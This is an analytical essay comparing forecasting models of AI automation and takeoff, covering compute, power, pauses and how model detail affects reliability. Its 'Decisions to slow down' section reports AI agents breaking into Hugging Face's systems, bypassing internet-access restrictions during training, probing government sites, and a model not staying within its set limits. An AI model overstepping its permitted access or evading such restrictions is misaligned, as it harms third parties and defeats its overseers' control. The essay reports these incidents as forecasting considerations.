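In all these models, capability rises smoothly. Progress can be very fast, but AI never gains a large group of abilities from a single discovery.

Automation could jump if many tasks depend on one missing ability, such as learning continually on the job. Suppose 30% of all tasks require it. On GATE's default curve, each OOM of effective compute automates about 15 percentage points more of all tasks, so automating that 30% would take two OOMs, or nearly two years at the current pace in Kwa's model. If one new method supplied the ability, AI might be able to do all of those tasks as soon as a company had trained a model using that method.

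*GATE* acknowledges this weakness of effective compute. The model puts an algorithm that halves the compute needed for existing abilities on the same scale as one that makes new tasks possible, though the two are very different. According to the paper, automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts. It would come later if the missing ability took many years to find, because more compute would achieve little in the meantime. Takeoff would still be short if the discovery came near the end.

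Recent evidence favours smooth progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which implies about eight points a year before that. Davidson gives a 6% chance to a jump worth ten years of progress at the earlier rate, which would add about 80 points at once. Nothing close to that has happened, even with the arrival of reasoning models, one of the largest changes in AI methods of the past few years. However, the index averages many benchmarks, so it would hide a jump in one ability, and such a jump could let AI do many more jobs if that ability was all it lacked.

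### Power, memory and very large training runs

Running AI chips also takes electricity and fast memory, and extra processors are of little use if either is scarce. The GATE model includes rising costs for rapid expansion, but the paper *GATE* lists electricity and advanced chip manufacturing among the limits that these costs may not fully capture. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model take the growth of compute as an input, so they reflect a shortage only if the modeller includes it in that projection.

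Electricity could become a problem within a few years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the largest training run needs three times as much compute each year, while chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of electricity, its power use doubles every year. Starting from 946 megawatts, it would reach 15 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. A company could spread the run over several sites, but it would still need the same total power.

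A shortage of memory chips would also raise prices, so each dollar would buy less compute. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that these four companies planned to increase capital spending by 77% that year. If spending on compute keeps growing at this rate, each dollar must buy about 47% more compute every year for compute to grow 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes. If shortages stopped that improvement, compute would grow only 1.77-fold a year, and reaching 99% automation of AI research at otherwise constant rates would take 6.7 years instead of 5.7. The real delay would be longer, because research also needs compute for experiments.

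*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates the effect on METR's trend. It assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so if compute growth halves, a doubling that took four months takes eight. In the OpenAI projections that the paper uses, compute growth slows from about 2028.

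We can apply the formula to the forecasts from METR's trend, which start from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If compute growth halves in January 2028, a one-year horizon comes about seven months late, in early 2029. A hundred-year horizon comes 33 months late, in mid-2033, because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. For the same reason, the paper finds longer delays at 80% reliability than at 50%. This calculation treats all past growth in horizons as coming from compute. If software would have improved without the growth in compute, the true delays are shorter.

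There may also be a limit on how large a single training run can be. Some steps in training have to happen in sequence, and moving data between chips takes time, so adding chips eventually stops helping. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph finding that this could severely restrict training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run of early 2025, for xAI's model Grok 3, used roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times GATE's starting value. If the largest run triples every year from there, it reaches 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027.

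Under GATE's default settings, full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Software can improve by at most four orders of magnitude, and extra inference can replace at most another 2.5. Training would therefore still need at least 10³⁰ FLOP of physical compute, which is in the range where it may become difficult.

Shortages delay the dates in every model that needs more chips, but they affect takeoff less consistently. In Davidson's fastest takeoffs, one company suddenly uses a much larger share of the world's chips. That could happen even if total supply were growing slowly, as long as the company could outbid its competitors and had enough power. The software-explosion models already assume that nobody adds chips, so a shortage would change their starting date but not their main result.

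### Decisions to slow down

None of the forecasts includes a deliberate slowdown. Kwa explicitly excludes one in his note for METR, and Davidson's adjustments allow only for ordinary testing and gradual release. By autumn 2026, companies had begun to slow some of their own work.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

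OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It will resume training only once it is confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

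The summer pauses were too short to matter much to a forecast. On a four-month doubling trend, a two-week delay lowers the time horizon by about 8%, which is too small a change for METR to detect. A longer pause would matter, though it might delay progress by less than its own length, because companies can keep acquiring chips. In Kwa's model, stopping all software research for six months while compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year delays automation by roughly four months, because the extra chips make up for about two months of the lost progress.

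Shelving a release, unlike pausing training, delays when customers can use a more capable model but not when AI could first do a task, because the company already has the model. If the company kept using it for its own research, the gap between the AI it uses and the AI available to the public would grow, and the eventual effect on the economy could be more sudden. In its September pause, OpenAI limited this by also restricting its own use of its most capable models.

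A company that gives up AI's help loses more research output as automation advances. With the middle values in Kwa's model, a company that stopped using AI altogether would lose about 18% of its research output if AI had automated 60% of the work, and about 62% if it had automated 99%. OpenAI's pause covered only its best models, so the loss from a pause like that would be smaller. Still, companies will have more reason to avoid a pause later in takeoff, when AI systems may also be more dangerous. CSET expects competition to push companies to automate research as fast as they can.

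In GATE, a single planner makes every decision, so the model can represent a government cap on training runs but not one company pausing while its rivals continue. *GATE* acknowledges that the model therefore misses companies' reasons for withholding or speeding up the use of new capabilities. A pause at one company delays the leading edge of AI only if that company is ahead or the others pause too.

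The effect of a pause on takeoff also depends on which milestones the model uses. On the middle path in Kwa's model, AI passed 20% of AI research around January 2025, so a long pause starting in late 2026 would lengthen a takeoff already under way. On Davidson's measure for the whole economy, AI has probably not reached 20%, so the same pause would mainly delay the start of takeoff.

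## Does more detail make a model more trustworthy?

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, the AI Futures Model has 33 and GATE has more than 40. A larger model can represent more of what drives AI progress, but each part needs a numerical value, and most of those values are guesses. Adding detail makes a forecast more trustworthy only when people can estimate the new inputs better than they could directly estimate the quantity those inputs help calculate.

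### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model by moving one input at a time from its cautious value to its aggressive one. These seven changed the length of takeoff most, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for full automation
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
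6. How much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far extra running time can make up for a smaller training run

The first two inputs rest mainly on comparisons with brains and impressions of language models, so the most influential inputs are also among the least certain. This is partly due to the test itself, because an input with a wider range can change the answer more.

Kwa ran a similar test for his METR note, fixing one parameter at a time and sampling the rest. Diminishing returns (β) and the slowness of automation (1/v) had the largest effect on the date of 99% automation. The median date stayed before 2036 until 1/v passed 3.6, and it was still 2034 with β at 0.9. The table shows the results of his equations when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

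| Input | Range | 99% automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Late 2028 to mid-2037 | Almost 9 years |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 | Late 2029 to late 2034 | 5 years |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 50% to 25% | Autumn 2031 to autumn 2033 | 2 years |
| Combined exponent, α + ζ | 1 to 0.8 | Early 2032 to early 2033 | 1 year |
| Labour's share | 0.35 to 0.12 | Mid-2032 to autumn 2032 | 4 months |

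Labour's share matters little because automation multiplies labour while the supply of chips also grows quickly, so research output rises fast whichever counts for more. The table leaves out the effect of anything Kwa holds fixed. If growth in chips and staff slows one year earlier, 99% automation comes about half a year later, which is a bigger change than the whole range for labour's share produces.

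In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the previous one. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and below 1, each takes less than the last. Kwa objects that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter's effect also depends on the other settings. With the parameter at 1, the model gave 2034 under Kokotajlo's settings, while a reader who made the same change on the model's website got 2042.

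The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. Several other inputs can also stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research and how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated.

Epoch AI's documentation for GATE recommends the model for studying broad patterns of automation and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. The documentation doesn't rank the inputs, but in tests by Potlogea and Ho, doubt about full automation cut the planner's AI investment by more than a third, while making the planner undervalue research barely changed it.

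### What detail adds

Forecasters can use a detailed model to estimate the effects of changes that have never happened. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the training of each new leading AI model, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A trend line plotted against time can't be used this way because it doesn't include compute. Someone could adjust the line by hand, but they would first have to work out how much a given cut in compute slows progress, which is what the larger model is meant to estimate.

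Detail can also show that some beliefs conflict. Davidson gives the example of someone who expects AI short of full automation to be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, thinks full automation won't need an enormous training run, and still expects decades to pass between that AI and full automation. If partly capable AI is worth that much, investors will pay for far larger training runs and the AI will speed up AI research, so training runs would reach the requirement within about ten years. The person has to give up one of the three beliefs, and might not have noticed the conflict without working through the numbers.

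People who forecast without a model can give inconsistent answers. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably automate every occupation, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions.

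Adding a mechanism can make a forecast less sensitive to its most uncertain input. When Davidson raised the training requirement from about 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, the Bio Anchors date moved 19 years, from 2043 to 2062, while the Full Takeoff Model date moved 12 years, from 2038 to 2050. In the Full Takeoff Model, partly capable AI arrives well before the requirement is met and speeds up the remaining work, so an error in the requirement shifts the date less. The comparison somewhat overstates this effect, because Davidson also widened the effective FLOP gap from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, and a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier.

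Detail can also help people find the source of a disagreement. When Lifland swapped his settings for Kokotajlo's one at a time, he found that the required time horizon explained most of the difference between their dates for an Automated Coder. This doesn't show which of them is right, though, and their forecasts have stayed about as far apart as before.

The case for detail is strongest when it replaces a guess that nobody could make well. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* needs an initial speed-up as an input, which they estimated from surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation. The AI Futures Model calculates the speed-up from coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, and can include the growth in chips up to that point. This is an improvement if forecasters can judge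 those inputs better than the speed-up itself. They probably can for experiment compute, but it is much less clear that they can for research taste, because there is so little evidence about it.

A more detailed model can also still leave out important mechanisms. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time needed to retrain models, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that similar omissions may remain. Until the same update, the code treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. As AI began to help, this approximation made the model underestimate the time to an Automated Coder. The developers had chosen it because a world without AI assistance was easier to simulate.

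### What a smaller model makes easier

A reader can check Kwa's two equations with a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but rebuilding GATE takes much longer. In early 2026, an Epoch AI researcher asked the coding agent Claude Code to recreate GATE's website from the paper and the original page. It produced a working site, but many of the results differed greatly from GATE's. The researcher guessed that the job would take someone who knew the paper several days, and that the calculations behind the site would be the hardest part. The researcher also thought some bugs might appear only after many people had tried unusual settings.

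Better coding agents will make large models easier to rebuild, but checking the code is only part of the work. A perfect copy of GATE would still contain more than 40 values that somebody had to choose. One reader of the AI Futures Model found its parameters overwhelming and felt obliged to trust whoever had estimated them. The developers replied that the website's five main sliders control the most influential inputs and that users can turn off some features. In practice, most users will therefore debate only a few of the model's 33 parameters.

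A larger model also has many more ways for guesses to interact. Kwa's 8 parameters form 28 pairs, the AI Futures Model's 33 form 528, and GATE's form more than 780. Interactions matter even in Kwa's model. The slowest values of β, 1/v and the starting share delay 99% automation by 2.3, 5.0 and 1.1 years when each is changed alone. Adding those delays would put 99% automation in early 2041, but changing all three inputs together puts it at about 2044. Testing one input at a time misses those extra three years.

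The modeller also has to decide which guesses tend to be wrong together. Kwa draws his parameters independently, which makes extreme dates rare. Davidson correlated his, but later thought the correlations were too strong and produced very short and very long takeoffs too often. A reader can consider each pair of parameters when there are 8 parameters, but nobody is likely to examine the 528 pairs among 33.

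Kwa also warns that complex models are prone to *overfitting*: with enough adjustable parameters, a model can match chance patterns in past data that don't help predict the future. Because these models have so little data, a greater danger is that forecasters adjust the parameters until the result feels right. A critic of the AI 2027 model said that if a curve is very sensitive to parameters chosen by intuition, one might as well draw it by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

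Having fewer parameters doesn't prevent this. Someone who wanted a particular date from Kwa's model could move the forecast by almost nine years by changing 1/v alone. But a reader would notice more easily, because there are so few parameters to check.

### Leaving something out also sets its value

Kwa's model has 8 parameters but relies on more than 8 assumptions, because leaving a mechanism out gives the same results as including it with a fixed value, often zero.

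| What the model leaves out | Equivalent assumption |
|---|---|
| Separate research taste, in Kwa's model | AI never gets better than people at choosing experiments |
| A bottleneck between labour and compute, in Kwa's model | ρ is exactly 0 |
| Easier doublings, in a plain time-horizon trend | Each doubling is exactly as hard as the last |
| Diminishing returns, in the AI 2027 model | β is exactly 0 |
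| AI's help with chip design, in the AI Futures Model | That help is exactly zero |

Some of these values are reasonable and others almost certainly aren't. Few people would defend a β of exactly zero, but the AI 2027 model used that value for months without its developers realising, because β wasn't an explicit parameter.

Leaving out AI's research taste can have a large effect on the forecast. In the middle run of Kwa's model, software efficiency is growing 2.8-fold a year when automation reaches 99%. If AI's research taste also tripled the value of each experiment, research output would triple, and software efficiency would at first grow 22-fold (2.8³) a year. Someone who sees only Kwa's graph might take the absence of this acceleration as a finding, when it results from leaving research taste out of the model.

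Fixing a value also makes a forecast look more certain. Suppose you give equal chances to the two horizon curves from the AI 2027 model, one reaching a ten-year horizon in 73 months and the other in 37. Your forecast has a range of three years. If you keep only the plain exponential because the parameter seems too hard to estimate, you get a single forecast of 73 months, although you have learned nothing new about AI.

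Simple trends also depend on choices that don't look like parameters. According to Epoch AI, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the tasks involve operating a computer by sight, but they grow at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, the gap equals about three years of progress. A forecaster who extends METR's software trend has decided which tasks matter, even if the calculation has only three inputs.

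### The same past, different futures

More data wouldn't necessarily settle these choices, because different values can fit the same history. Suppose research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year for a decade and software efficiency has tripled each year. In the semi-endogenous law, steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, which is 1.2 here. So λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25 both fit the decade perfectly.

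Now suppose AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, after which effort goes on growing 2.5-fold a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth in each past year | 3 times | 3 times |
| Immediate increase in the growth rate | 4 times | 2 times |
| Software growth in the first year with AI | 15 times | 7 times |
| Eventual gain over the old path | 16 times | 16 times |

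Both versions end up equally far ahead of the old path, but one gets there much faster, and a takeoff model is supposed to predict that speed. Another decade of steady growth wouldn't show which version is right. Researchers would need to see effort change abruptly, or run experiments in which some teams get much more labour than others.

The example counts against both large and small models. A model with separate values for λ and β has a parameter that historical data can't determine, so its developers have to guess. Setting λ to 1 to avoid the problem makes the guess implicitly. With the larger model, developers can at least show how much the answer depends on the guess by varying both values and reporting the results.

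### Do the AI Futures Model's conclusions survive simplification?

Kwa writes in his METR note that the conclusions of the AI Futures Model are "fairly robust to simplifications". His evidence is that a model with a quarter as many parameters still predicts very powerful AI in the 2030s.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two models aren't fully independent. Kwa took much of his model's structure and several of his guesses from the AI Futures Model, and his chip supply roughly follows that model's path after 2030. If effective compute is a poor measure of ability, both models will be wrong in the same way.

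Kwa also changed many things at once. Some of his simplifications delay automation and others bring it forward, so a similar date could mean that each change has little effect or that several large effects cancelled out. A better test would remove one feature of the AI Futures Model at a time and keep everything else fixed.

Making the AI Futures Model's time-horizon curve a plain exponential removes a parameter, but it delays the Automated Coder by five years on Kokotajlo's settings and by much more on Lifland's, so the forecast isn't very robust to this simplification. Kwa can't consistently treat this as a fault of the model and also call its conclusions robust to simplification in general. He has shown only that a forecaster can replace time horizons with a direct estimate of how much research AI has automated and still get a date in the early 2030s, if the estimate is about right.

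His result doesn't show whether the takeoff forecasts are robust, because he removed the part of the model that produces them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more, for the time being, than better estimates of any parameter.

### Uplift or time horizon?

Kwa wanted to base forecasts on uplift rather than time horizons, because he saw no empirical basis for guessing that an AI with a time horizon of 125 years would be just good enough to automate coding, or that each doubling of the time horizon would be about 10% faster than the last. Lifland doubted that uplift would give a much narrower range, though he was more open to it doing slightly better than time horizons. They agreed only that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

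Kokotajlo was already sympathetic in December 2025, when he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he would much prefer to extrapolate a trend in coding uplift, if someone had run a good study of it every six months for the past few years. He could then estimate when every engineer would work ten times faster, which he considered a more natural sign of advanced AI than any particular time horizon.

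By August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight of its three methods. Its forecasters thought it was clearer what level of uplift an Automated Coder implies, and they expected uplift minus one to follow an exponential more closely than time horizons do. They still considered time horizons easier to measure. The developers had moved most of the way to Kwa's position before the end of the year, mainly because uplift makes a better target, not because measurements of it had improved much.

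The two approaches now share a formula. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so

uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right side is the ratio of automated to unautomated work, which grows exponentially in Kwa's model whenever effective compute does. The AI Futures Project's three-parameter model assumes the same growth for uplift minus one. If uplift means the same thing in both models, they differ here only in how fast uplift minus one grows. With Kwa's middle values and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, it doubles about every nine months, compared with five months in Kokotajlo's estimate. To match that estimate, 1/v would have to be about 1.5, at the fast end of Kwa's range. Kokotajlo's doubling time may be shorter partly because it covers only coding, which AI is automating faster than the rest of research.

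Lifland's doubt about narrower ranges is still warranted, because switching from time horizons to uplift has removed less uncertainty than one might hope. Kokotajlo once considered time horizons from one month to a hundred years for an Automated Coder, a range that takes about 40 months to cross if the horizon doubles every four months. The estimates of current uplift he considered in August run from 1.04 to 4, so uplift minus one could be anything from 0.04 to 3. That range spans about six doublings, or 31 months at five months per doubling.

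However, it has moved most of the uncertainty from the target to the starting point, which can be measured. A trial that avoided the selection problems in METR's second study could rule out much of the range from 1.04 to 4 within months. Nobody can check the target, the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, until someone has built one.
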